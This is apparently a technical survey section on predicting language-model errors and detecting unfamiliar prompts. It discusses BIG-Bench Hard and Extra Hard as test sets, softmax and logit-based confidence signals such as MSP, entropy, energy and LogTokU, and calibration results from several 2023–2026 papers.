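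Corrupting a prompt's wording leaves the right answer unchanged. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupt multiple-choice vocabulary questions by increasing amounts, rephrasing them and inserting special characters, to raise epistemic uncertainty without changing aleatoric uncertainty. In their preliminary experiments with synthetic data, unfamiliar queries had roughly this effect on larger models, but changed both kinds of uncertainty in smaller ones.

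Finally, researchers can test models on material newer than their training data. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tests ways of correcting a model's forecasts on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after August 2025. Several standard correction methods made calibration worse on these questions, while the paper's own method still improved it. The questions also came from a different platform than the main dataset, so they differ from it in more than date. This approach works only for models whose training data end before the cutoff date. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the outcomes of these questions.

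### What BBH contains

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a subset of BIG-Bench, a benchmark to which 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues looked for the tasks that language models still did badly on. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the filters that reduced the set to 23 tasks. They excluded any task that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters. They also excluded tasks whose grading needed anything beyond multiple choice or exact matching, and tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

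Two of them show the range. An item from Boolean Expressions is

not ( ( not not True ) )

The two inner negations cancel, so the bracket is True and the answer is False. An item from Date Understanding gives tomorrow's date as 11/12/2019, in the American format, and the model has to work out the date one year ago today, which is 11/11/2018. Other tasks involve sorting words, following objects as people swap them, recognising sarcasm and putting adjectives in the right order.

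Papers report different sizes for BBH. Some count 27 tasks because the released files split logical deduction and object tracking by the number of objects, as *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) explains. Reported item counts also vary, from about 5,800 to 6,500. This difference is about the size of three tasks, so some copies probably omit a few tasks. Scores from different papers therefore may not cover the same questions.

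BIG-Bench Hard's tasks are varied, but their format is narrow. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, count eight tasks with only two possible answers and five more with at most five. The prompts average about 700 characters. Some items also have shortcuts. In a task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer is always "triangle" when the commands contain exactly three straight lines.

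### A held-out set for instruction tuning

One of BBH's first uses was to test whether instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) helps with tasks outside the training collection. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) tested models on eight tasks from Google's Flan 2022 collection, which has 1,836 training tasks, and on two benchmarks kept out of it, BBH and the exam-style MMLU. With worked examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 XL (3 billion parameters) scored 39.3% on BBH, while the best model of the same size tuned on another collection scored 30.8%. Without them, Flan-T5 XL scored 26.2%, slightly less than the 28.1% of a model tuned on the older Flan 2021 collection.

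The researchers also removed parts of the training recipe one at a time. When they removed the training prompts that contained worked examples, the score fell from 39.3% to 30.8%. So part of the gain on these "unseen" tasks came from practice with the prompt format, which was in the tuning data even though the tasks were not.

Worked examples also complicate the use of BBH as an unseen-task test, because a model that has just read three solved items from a task has some familiarity with it. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the code-writing model Codex examples with deliberately invalid reasoning and correct final answers. On average it did nearly as well as with valid reasoning, and better than with no worked examples. The examples must have helped through something besides their logic, plausibly by showing the form of the task. Anyone who uses BBH as an unfamiliar set should therefore report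 whether the prompts included examples.

### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues report that the best models had passed 90% on BBH by early 2025 and that, as a result, the latest model evaluations no longer included it.

How well an OOD flag on BBH predicts a wrong answer depends on the model's accuracy. A detector might flag every BBH prompt because none of them resembles its reference data. For Flan-T5 XL, which scores 39.3%, about 61% of the flagged prompts would lead to wrong answers. For a model that scores 90%, only 10% would. The detector would therefore be passable at detecting the first model's errors but poor at detecting the second's, even though the prompts, reference data and flags are the same.

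BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that needs similar skills. The new prompts are about six times longer on average, and answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash were about seven times longer. Many tasks also require a model to go against habits it has learned. In one, the model must sort words by an alphabet in which r and p are swapped, and in another it must work out the adjective order of an invented variant of English from examples.

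The researchers revised each task until two reference models both scored below 70%. Making the Boolean expressions longer had no effect, because the reference model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. To prevent this, they had to replace some of the True and False values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." A task may therefore be "unseen" in only a weak sense, since a model that was never trained on these expressions could still convert them into something very common in its training data.

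In early 2025, the best general-purpose model averaged 23.9% on BBEH, and the best reasoning model, o3-mini, averaged 54.2%. Random answers averaged 8.4%. The headline figures for the two models are lower, at 9.8% and 44.8%, because they are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply. Much stronger models have come out since, but small models still scored low a year later. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model of about 7 billion parameters reached 14.3% after extra training on synthetic reasoning problems.

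BBEH has the opposite fault to BBH as a test set for detectors. If a model gets 86% of the prompts wrong, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 86%. The researchers also chose tasks that models found difficult, so unfamiliar prompts and wrong answers go together by design, at least for models like those of early 2025. An OOD detector tested on BBEH mixed with easier questions would therefore seem to catch errors, for the same reason as the detector with an AUROC of 0.62 in the earlier example.

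### PredictaBoard

The most direct test of error prediction with BBH as the unfamiliar set is PredictaBoard, by Pacchiardi and colleagues. It tests assessors, separate predictors that estimate whether a model will answer a prompt correctly before the model writes anything. BBH is out of distribution relative to the assessor's training data. The study measures whether an assessor can still predict which prompts the model will answer correctly when all of them are of a new kind, not whether it can tell BBH prompts from familiar ones.

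The reference data are 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The researchers collected the results of 41 language models on these questions and split the questions at random into training, validation and test sets. They also had results on 5,761 BBH items for 38 of the models, all from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, but not for the other three, which are versions of GPT-4o.

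Each assessor uses only the text of the question. The researchers turned the text into numbers in four ways, from simple counts of short sequences to OpenAI's text embeddings, and trained three kinds of classifier on each. With 41 models, this gives 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 model-assessor pairs, of which 456 can be tested on BBH.

Even on familiar questions, most assessors performed close to chance. A few reached an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. No text representation was consistently best. The strongest model answered 75% of MMLU-Pro correctly. When paired with an assessor, the strongest models could answer a good share of prompts within a 20% error tolerance, but that share dropped drastically at a tolerance of 10%.

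On BBH, the assessors did worse, especially in calibration. The paper shows the AUROCs and Winkler's scores for BBH only as box plots, without listing the values, so they can't be compared exactly with the 0.7. The predictably valid regions were also smaller, and different pairs ranked highest.

The change in the top-ranked pairs between MMLU-Pro and BBH is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 20% tolerance, the best pair on MMLU-Pro included a version of GPT-4o, which could not appear in the BBH ranking. The size of the region also depends on the model's accuracy, so a model that is good at BBH can move up even with a mediocre assessor. And with hundreds of pairs, most of which have little skill, the top five depend partly on luck.

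The drop in calibration may simply reflect a difference in the model's accuracy on the two benchmarks. Suppose a model gets 50% of MMLU-Pro right and 65% of BBH. An assessor trained on MMLU-Pro will tend to predict success rates around 50%, so its predictions on BBH will be about 15 points too low even if it ranks the prompts perfectly. A few dozen graded BBH answers would correct most of that error, but they would not help with a loss of AUROC.

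The paper's examples suggest why ranking could suffer as well. For the leading GPT-4o pair, the five right answers that the assessor rated least likely to be correct were all to long legal problems, with predicted probabilities of 0.35 to 0.39. The wrong answers it rated most likely to be correct were to short questions on arithmetic, biology and psychological testing, at 0.94 to 0.97. The assessor seems to have learned that long legal questions are hard and short questions are easy. That rule works reasonably well on MMLU-Pro but is of little use for Boolean expressions and shuffled objects.

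The study has no assessor trained on BBH for comparison, so it can't show whether the shift made the predictions worse or whether errors on BBH are simply harder to predict from the text. *DUD* includes this comparison for TriviaQA, so its result is easier to interpret. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work by Schellaert and colleagues, in which assessors predicted success on more than 100 BIG-Bench tasks better than the models' own confidence did. That makes it unlikely that errors on such tasks are inherently unpredictable.

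### Other uncertainty tests on BBH

A larger study with a similar design gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main problem. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) trained error predictors on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The study tested the predictors on six other datasets, including 6,509 BBH items, with answers from six open reasoning models. Unlike PredictaBoard's assessors, most of these predictors use the model's written reasoning or its internal representations.

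A text classifier applied to the model's reasoning had the highest average AUROC across all six test sets, at 0.672. The best method based on internal representations averaged 0.659, and asking the model for its confidence averaged 0.603. The lowest average ECE was 0.148. More complex designs were not reliably better than simple ones.

Calibration on BBH was among the better results. It was worst on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, where nearly every method was badly calibrated. The training data included 1,000 questions from MedQA, another medical set, but nothing that matched BBH as closely. If distance from the training data were the main cause of poor calibration, calibration should have been worse on BBH than on MedMCQA.

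When cleaning the data, the researchers excluded about 6.5% of the models' outputs, mainly because the outputs were empty or stuck in a loop. Only 44,409 of the smallest model's 51,951 test answers remained. Unfamiliar prompts may be especially likely to cause such failures, so the exclusions could make the predictors look more robust than they are.

Other researchers use BBH as an ordinary test set, with no reference distribution. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence signals that need no training, using nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's own method traces the answer back to the reasoning tokens that influenced it most and uses those tokens to estimate the answer's probability. The table gives averages over the models, with the maths benchmark MATH for comparison.

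| Signal | AUROC, MATH | AUROC, BBH | ECE, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.316 |
| Attention-based method | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.242 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.742 | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.790 | 0.636 | 0.453 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.397 |

Agreement among samples performs much better than the other methods on BBH, but the paper reports the same AUROC and standard deviation for it on MATH, which could be a copying error. The researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that is always certain gets an ECE of 0.50 regardless of its real accuracy, and the ECE values are not typical of everyday use.

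The probability of the whole response shows the largest drop in score from MATH to BBH, which Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute to response length. On MATH, wrong answers tend to be longer, so the signal scores higher by detecting length. On BBH, the examples in the prompt keep right and wrong answers at similar lengths for most models. The lower BBH score is probably the fairer one, and unfamiliarity need not explain any of the drop.

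An average over BBH can also hide large differences between tasks and models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) rewrote three BBH tasks so that models had to explain their answers. Its uncertainty signal combines disagreement among one model's answers with disagreement between models. On Boolean Expressions, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 across five models. On Disambiguation QA, where the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. The highest AUROC there was for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest accuracy, at 44%.

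### Separating unfamiliarity from everything else

Researchers can verify that BBH was held out from a detector's training data or from a tuning collection. But its questions have been public since 2022, and developers disclose so little about pretraining data that researchers can hardly verify BBH is absent from it. A high score doesn't prove that a model memorised the answers, since the model may just be better at reasoning, but it makes it hard to defend calling the tasks "unseen".

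*ConfidenceBench* (2026) keeps its questions secret to reduce contamination, but this means outsiders can't check individual items. Some BBH tasks allow an easier remedy. For example, a short program can generate new Boolean expressions and compute their values, so anyone can compare a detector's performance on the published items and on new ones. If it does equally well on both, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

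Difficulty is harder to remove because BBH's designers chose tasks that were difficult. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 11 models, found them most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A confidence score tuned on easy questions could therefore look overconfident on BBH even if the tasks were familiar. One control is to compare BBH with familiar questions that the model gets wrong equally often. Another is to compute the AUROC within each task and average the results, so that a detector can't score higher just by separating hard tasks from easy ones.

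The number of options matters even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40, and a detector perfectly separates the known answers from the guesses. With two options, 20 guesses are right and 20 are wrong. Each of the 20 errors then outranks the 60 known answers and ties with the 20 lucky guesses, so

AUROC = (60 + 20/2) / 80 = 0.875

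With ten options, only 4 guesses are right, and the AUROC is (60 + 4/2) / 64, or about 0.97. The detector recognises guesses just as well in the first case, but lucky guesses lower its score. Moving from MMLU-Pro to BBH, where eight of the 23 tasks have two possible answers, could lower a detector's score for this reason alone. Giving both sets the same number of options would remove this effect, and matching prompt lengths would remove the effect of length.

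Holding out one BBH task at a time would also help. The detector would be trained on 22 tasks and tested on the remaining one, which would be new but come from the same source, with similar formats and grading. Comparing its performance with that of a detector trained on other items from the held-out task would show how much performance drops because the task is new.

Even then, a new task may be harder than the others. Researchers could vary novelty and difficulty separately by adapting the swapped alphabet in BBEH. They could generate short and long lists of words and ask a model to sort each list twice, once by the ordinary alphabet and once with two letters exchanged. Sorting a long list in ordinary order is familiar but hard, while sorting a short list in the altered order is unfamiliar but fairly easy. The instructions would be almost the same length, a program could grade every answer,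 and researchers could create new items by swapping different letters. An OOD detector should flag only the prompts with the altered alphabet, and an error detector should flag only wrongly sorted lists.

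## Signals read from the softmax

A model's own token probabilities require the least extra computation of any warning signal, because the model already computes them while generating the answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the next-token distribution the simplest and most common baseline for measuring uncertainty. It suits tasks where a single token gives the answer, such as multiple-choice questions. Longer answers require combining many token probabilities into one score, and different ways of combining them can rank the same answers differently.

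### Five scores for one answer

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "It is Canberra." The table gives made-up probabilities for the four tokens, each the model's top choice at its step.

| Token | It | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At the third step, the model gave the other half of the probability to Sydney (0.40) and Melbourne (0.10).

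Maximum softmax probability looks at one step:

MSP = maxᵢ p(i)

The softmax probability is 0.50 at "Canberra" and 0.90 at the full stop, so the answer's score depends on which token is used. Some methods score a long answer by its last token, which here is the full stop.

Token entropy uses the whole distribution at a step:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

With natural logarithms, the entropy H at the third step is 0.94. If the model had spread the other half of the probability evenly over 50 cities, MSP would still be 0.50, but H would be 2.65. Entropy therefore distinguishes uncertainty among a few candidates from uncertainty among many.

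The other three scores cover the whole answer of T tokens. Sequence probability is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T = 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.342

This product shrinks as answers get longer. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a sequence probability of only 0.08. Length-normalised probability corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

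P^(1/T) = 0.342^(1/4) ≈ 0.765

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ) ≈ 1.31

It equals 1 divided by the length-normalised probability, so the two scores always put answers in the same order of confidence.

More probable answers are not always more accurate. *When are likely answers right?* compared ways of making a model produce more probable text. Sampling from a "power distribution", which raises the probabilities of whole answers to a power so that likely answers become likelier, often gave answers that were both more probable and more often correct than those from ordinary low-temperature sampling. Methods that search for the single most probable answer, such as beam search, often found answers that were more probable but less often correct. Sequence probability may therefore be least reliable when a system has selected answers for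 their high probability.

### Why a high probability can mislead

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, with no option for "none of these", and they depend only on the differences between logits. If every candidate fits the prompt badly, the one that fits slightly less badly can still get most of the probability.

Larger logits can make this worse. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying the network's internal representation by a set of weights. Leaving aside any constant terms, tripling every value in the representation triples every logit. Logits of (3, 1, 1) would become (9, 3, 3), and the top probability would rise from 0.79 to 0.995 without any new information about which token is right. Most language models rescale the representation just before the last layer, which limits the effect, but the softmax still can't reject all the candidates.

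Filler tokens cause a different problem. If the model surrounds "Canberra" with nine predictable tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the length-normalised probability rises from 0.765 to 0.92, even though the probability of "Canberra" is still only 0.50. On an unfamiliar question, a model may predict the usual wording of an answer well but be unable to predict which name belongs in it. Its average confidence would then mostly reflect the familiar wording.

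Some methods give more weight to the tokens that matter. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes two. TokenSAR weights each token by its relevance to the meaning, and CoT-UQ has the language model pick out keywords. Both depend on a model judging relevance correctly, which may be harder on unfamiliar material.

Low probabilities are ambiguous too. A model might give "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" probabilities of 0.3 each. It is then 90% sure of the city, but each answer looks doubtful by itself. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

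Grouping does not help when a question has several right answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked Llama 2 to name a US president. The most likely first token of the name had a probability of 0.377, although the model could have answered correctly in many ways. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model put a very high probability on one hypothesis, apparently because it had learned only one. A probability threshold would have flagged the question about presidents, which is easy, and passed the one about the universe, which is unsolved.

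Training contributes to this because, when one example names Obama and another names Washington, each raises the probability of its own answer and lowers that of the other. The model can therefore learn both answers well and still give neither a high probability.

### What tuning for chat does to the probabilities

In pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If an answer follows a prompt 70% of the time, the model minimises its average loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. Pretraining thus rewards calibration, at least on text like the training data.

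*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that calibration can extend from tokens to meanings. It measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. By this measure, base models, which have had no later tuning, were remarkably well calibrated on various open-ended question-answering tasks. The paper's theory predicts such calibration when a model can easily predict its own distribution over meanings before it starts to write. A task the model can only solve by working through it may not meet that condition, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar reasoning problems.

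Later tuning can remove the incentive for a model to match its probabilities to each answer's chance of being right. Suppose developers give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and two answers have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives the better answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The reward therefore favours certainty, even though the better answer has only a 70% chance of being right. Real tuning is more complicated and usually limits how far the model changes, but it still pushes the model towards certainty.

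Luo, Wang and colleagues report in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that pretrained models are typically well calibrated, while tuned models often assign high confidence to both right and wrong answers. The researchers propose using the pretrained model to recalibrate the tuned one without labelled answers.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final answer is conditional on that reasoning. Once the reasoning has reached "42", the model will write "42" with near certainty, whether or not the reasoning was sound. This may be why the average probability of the answer's tokens was so badly calibrated on BBH in the comparison by Li, Qiang and colleagues.

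### Keeping the size of the logits

Several signals try to recover what the softmax throws away. Take two prompts for which the three candidate tokens have these logits:

| Score | (10, 8, 8) | (3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 3 |
| Energy score | 10.2 | 3.2 |

The softmax gives both prompts the same probabilities, because the gaps between the logits are the same. The maximum logit is simply the largest raw score. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, the same sum that the softmax divides by:

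energy score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here, a low energy score is a warning that the prompt may be unfamiliar, because familiar inputs are expected to produce large logits. The second prompt should therefore be the less familiar one. Some papers define energy with a minus sign, so in those papers a high score is the warning.

The energy score also equals the maximum logit minus log(MSP), so for a given maximum logit it rises as the model becomes less confident. Logits of (10, 10, 10) have an MSP of only 0.33, but their energy score is 11.1, higher than the 10.2 for (10, 8, 8). This may suit OOD detection, since a prompt with three strong candidates may be very familiar. For detecting errors on a question with one right answer, the score should instead fall as the model becomes less confident.

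Real vocabularies make the sum harder to interpret. If another 100,000 tokens each had a logit of 0, they would dominate the sum, and the energy scores would be about 11.8 and 11.5 instead of 10.2 and 3.2. Whether this happens depends on how far the logits of the remaining tokens are below those of the leading tokens.

Logits have no natural zero. Subtracting 7 from each of (10, 8, 8) gives (3, 1, 1), and a model that made this change everywhere would write exactly the same text, although its energy scores would shift by 7. An energy score of 3.2 is therefore meaningless on its own. An engineer can only compare it with the scores that the same model gives to prompts from the reference distribution. This comparison assumes that the overall level of the logits varies with the prompt's familiarity rather than for an unrelated reason.

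### LogTokU and logits as evidence

Ma and colleagues argue that the level of the logits carries information. In their example, one model's training data contains a question three times, with answers a, b and c once each, and another's contains it 3,000 times with the same three answers. The softmax may give one third to each answer in both cases. They claim that training accumulates evidence in the logits, so the second model's logits should be larger.

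Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits as the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and its parameters behave rather like counts, in that larger ones mean less doubt about what the probabilities are. With α₀ as the sum of the parameters, LogTokU computes two quantities for each token:

aleatoric uncertainty = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) × (ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

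epistemic uncertainty = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. For logits of (10, 8, 8), the epistemic uncertainty is 3/29, or 0.10, and for (3, 1, 1) it is 3/8, or 0.38. The aleatoric uncertainties are 1.06 and 0.78, respectively. LogTokU defines a token's reliability as 1 divided by the product of the two uncertainties, which gives 9.2 for the first prompt and 3.4 for the second.

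The two uncertainties define four cases. Ma and colleagues illustrate them with a medical conversation.

| Aleatoric | Epistemic | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model lacks knowledge | Recommending chromium to a diabetes patient |
| Low | High | One token stands out on little evidence | Repeating a drug name from earlier in the text |
| Low | Low | The model knows the next token | The fixed phrase "has been" |
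| High | Low | Several tokens would do | A comma |

This could solve the problem of the presidents, because low probability with strong evidence falls into the last case. LogTokU scores a whole answer by averaging the reliability of its least reliable tokens, so commas should no longer mask a doubtful name in the score.

The theoretical case for reading logits as evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training loss does not change when all the logits shift by the same amount. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) give identical probabilities and so the same loss. They reply that the loss can be rewritten as one used for training evidence-based classifiers, plus terms that restrain the size of the logits. The algebra is correct, but the total loss is still unaffected by the shift, so the other parts cancel any penalty that one part puts on it. Familiar text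 may still end up with larger logits as a side effect of training, but only experiments can establish that.

Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted an answer as right if BLEURT, an automatic similarity score, was above 0.5. The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Probability | Entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
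|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.492 | 0.718 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.537 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.573 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.629 | 0.697 |

LogTokU beats entropy for every model, by 0.02 to 0.08. Semantic entropy does very poorly, probably in large part because of the dataset, since a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in every sample. Answer length may contribute to LogTokU's score, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a few very unreliable tokens. The comparison includes no length baseline.

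In a second test, models labelled the emotions in tweets and could offer a second label at the risk of losing a point. Using epistemic uncertainty instead of entropy to decide when to offer one raised Llama 2 13B's normalised score from 74.9% to 86.2%. This fits the claim that LogTokU identifies when more than one token is acceptable.

Neither test compares familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones. When Ma and colleagues judge whole answers, they also treat only the first of the four cases as unreliable. They count a token that stands out on little evidence as reliable, although they say elsewhere that this case carries some risk. A confident guess about something new would look like this, so the scheme could miss it.

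### Fifteen chat models on multiple-choice questions

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) ran the broadest test of MSP on chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 15 models questions from five sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (deciding whom or what a sentence refers to). They used two phrasings of the prompt and took the MSP at the token for the chosen letter. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the question sets and phrasings.

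| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.384 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.255 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.092 | 0.833 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.167 | 0.842 | – |

The models were generally overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models but was also the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. It mostly guessed, and its confidence was suitably low. GPT-4o's probabilities matched how often it was right less closely, but they separated its right answers from its wrong ones far better.

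More accurate models had higher AUROCs for MSP, with a correlation of 0.81. Plaut and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty information in MSP becomes more refined as models improve. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, though, because lucky guesses lower the AUROC even of a detector that recognises every guess. With four options, lucky guesses would limit such a detector's AUROC to 0.60 for a model with 29% accuracy and to 0.96 for one with 81%.

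The same arithmetic may help explain why MSP did worst on WinoGrande, with an average AUROC of 0.58. WinoGrande has only two options per question, and at the average accuracy of 59%, even a perfect detector of guesses would reach just 0.66. Plaut and colleagues suspect the dataset's deliberately tricky sentences caused the low score.

MSP had a higher AUROC than the maximum raw logit for 10 of the 13 models where both were available, and the gap was widest for Llama 3.1 70B. This counts against the idea that normalisation destroys the most useful information. It doesn't refute Ma and colleagues, because they attribute the failure of probability to questions with several acceptable next tokens, and a multiple-choice question has only one right letter. The size of the logits may be useful for free-form answers but mostly noise for multiple-choice questions.

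Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain when the MSP fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer scored one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer minus two. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Always answering | With abstention | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −111.8 | −5.7 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 | 46% |
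| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2% |

Falcon 7B's huge gain is unimpressive because refusing every question would have scored 0. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more informative. The model was barely useful when it answered every question, and a simple threshold made it much better. GPT-4o gained little because it made few errors and the threshold rarely withheld its answers.

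Varying the method had little effect on the results. Multiplying the MSPs of all the tokens in a response gave almost the same correlation with accuracy. Adding five worked examples to the prompt slightly lowered the AUROCs overall.

These results concern error detection on well-known public benchmarks, in a format that developers train their models to handle. The study has no reference distribution, so it can't show how MSP behaves as prompts become less familiar. Saeed and colleagues found that certified thresholds on the highest option probability often failed on shifted prompts. For free-form answers, two detectors based on distances inside the network, NCI and fDBD, have outperformed perplexity.

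### The University of Miami method

In autumn 2026, news reports such as Finance.ua's *Вчені розробили метод, який може навчити ШІ казати «я не знаю»* described a mathematical method from the University of Miami that might let chatbots say "I don't know". The university, the 116 experiments and the model families all match those in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, January 2026). The method leaves the softmax unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of complete answers afterwards.

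The method puts the same question to the model several times and computes each answer's sequence probability. To estimate how unstable each probability is, it turns the set of probabilities into a smooth curve and treats the curve as the wave function of a quantum system. It then constructs a matrix that has this curve as an eigenvector, changes the matrix slightly and measures how much the eigenvectors change near each answer's probability. The calculation runs on an ordinary graphics processor.

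Let p be an answer's original probability and U its estimated instability. The method replaces p with the value q that maximises

−log(q² + (1 − q)²) − (λ/U) × KL(q‖p)

The first term is a form of entropy and is largest at q = 1/2. The second penalizes moving q away from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is weak when U is large, so unstable probabilities move towards 1/2 and stable ones stay close to their original values.

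Finally, the method groups answers with the same meaning and adds up their probabilities. It measures the spread of the groups with Rényi entropy, −log Σ p², where p is now each group's share of the total probability. A high value suggests that the model is making things up.

Vipulanandan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" In ten attempts, the model answered Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Saudi Arabia's probability-weighted share fell from 0.888 to 0.859 after the adjustment, although the accompanying text describes this as an increase.

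The same example shows that the quantum step may contribute little. The paper reports an entropy of 0.225 for standard semantic entropy and 0.130 for the new method, and credits the drop to accounting for uncertainty. But the two figures use different entropy formulas. Applying Rényi entropy to the unadjusted shares gives 0.101, so the change of formula accounts for the whole drop, and the adjustment then raised the entropy to 0.130. The adjustment could still be useful if it raises entropy more for wrong answers than for right ones, but a single example can't show that.

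The 116 experiments used eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They also varied the numerical precision of the stored parameters. Vipulanandan and colleagues summarise the results as win rates, which are how often each method beat each of the others. The new method came out ahead on both AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Win rates don't measure the size of the wins, so a method can win most comparisons by small margins.

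None of these experiments tests whether the method recognises unfamiliar prompts, and none has a model tell a user that it doesn't know. An engineer would still need to choose a threshold, and the paper warns against using a single one because the adjustment changed scores most unpredictably in the middle of the range. According to Finance.ua, the researchers hope that models will eventually express uncertainty, offer the most likely answers or ask for more context. The news report also mentions estimating the probability of answers the model could have given but didn't, which may belong to later work.

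### Which models reveal their probabilities

Anyone running an open-weight model, such as Llama or Qwen, can read every logit. Users of commercial models can read only what the provider's API returns. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o, for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each step. Google's API returned them for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's returned none for Claude. Providers decide this separately for each model and have since released newer ones, so this may not hold for current flagship models. Engineers should check the documentation for the exact version they use.

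Log-probabilities are enough to compute MSP, sequence probability and perplexity, and the top 20 usually allow a fair estimate of token entropy. The maximum logit, the energy score and LogTokU require the raw logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the energy score, and log-probabilities alone cannot separate the two. This is why the comparison of MSP with the maximum logit has no entry for GPT-4o.

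*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents a method for closed models that don't expose their logits. It trains an open proxy model to reproduce the closed model's responses, then feeds each prompt and response through the proxy and applies evidence-based scoring to the proxy's logits. The score measures how well the response fits what the proxy has learned. The proxy may imitate the closed model poorly on prompts unlike those it was trained on, so the score could be least reliable on the prompts that most need checking.

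## Distances inside the network

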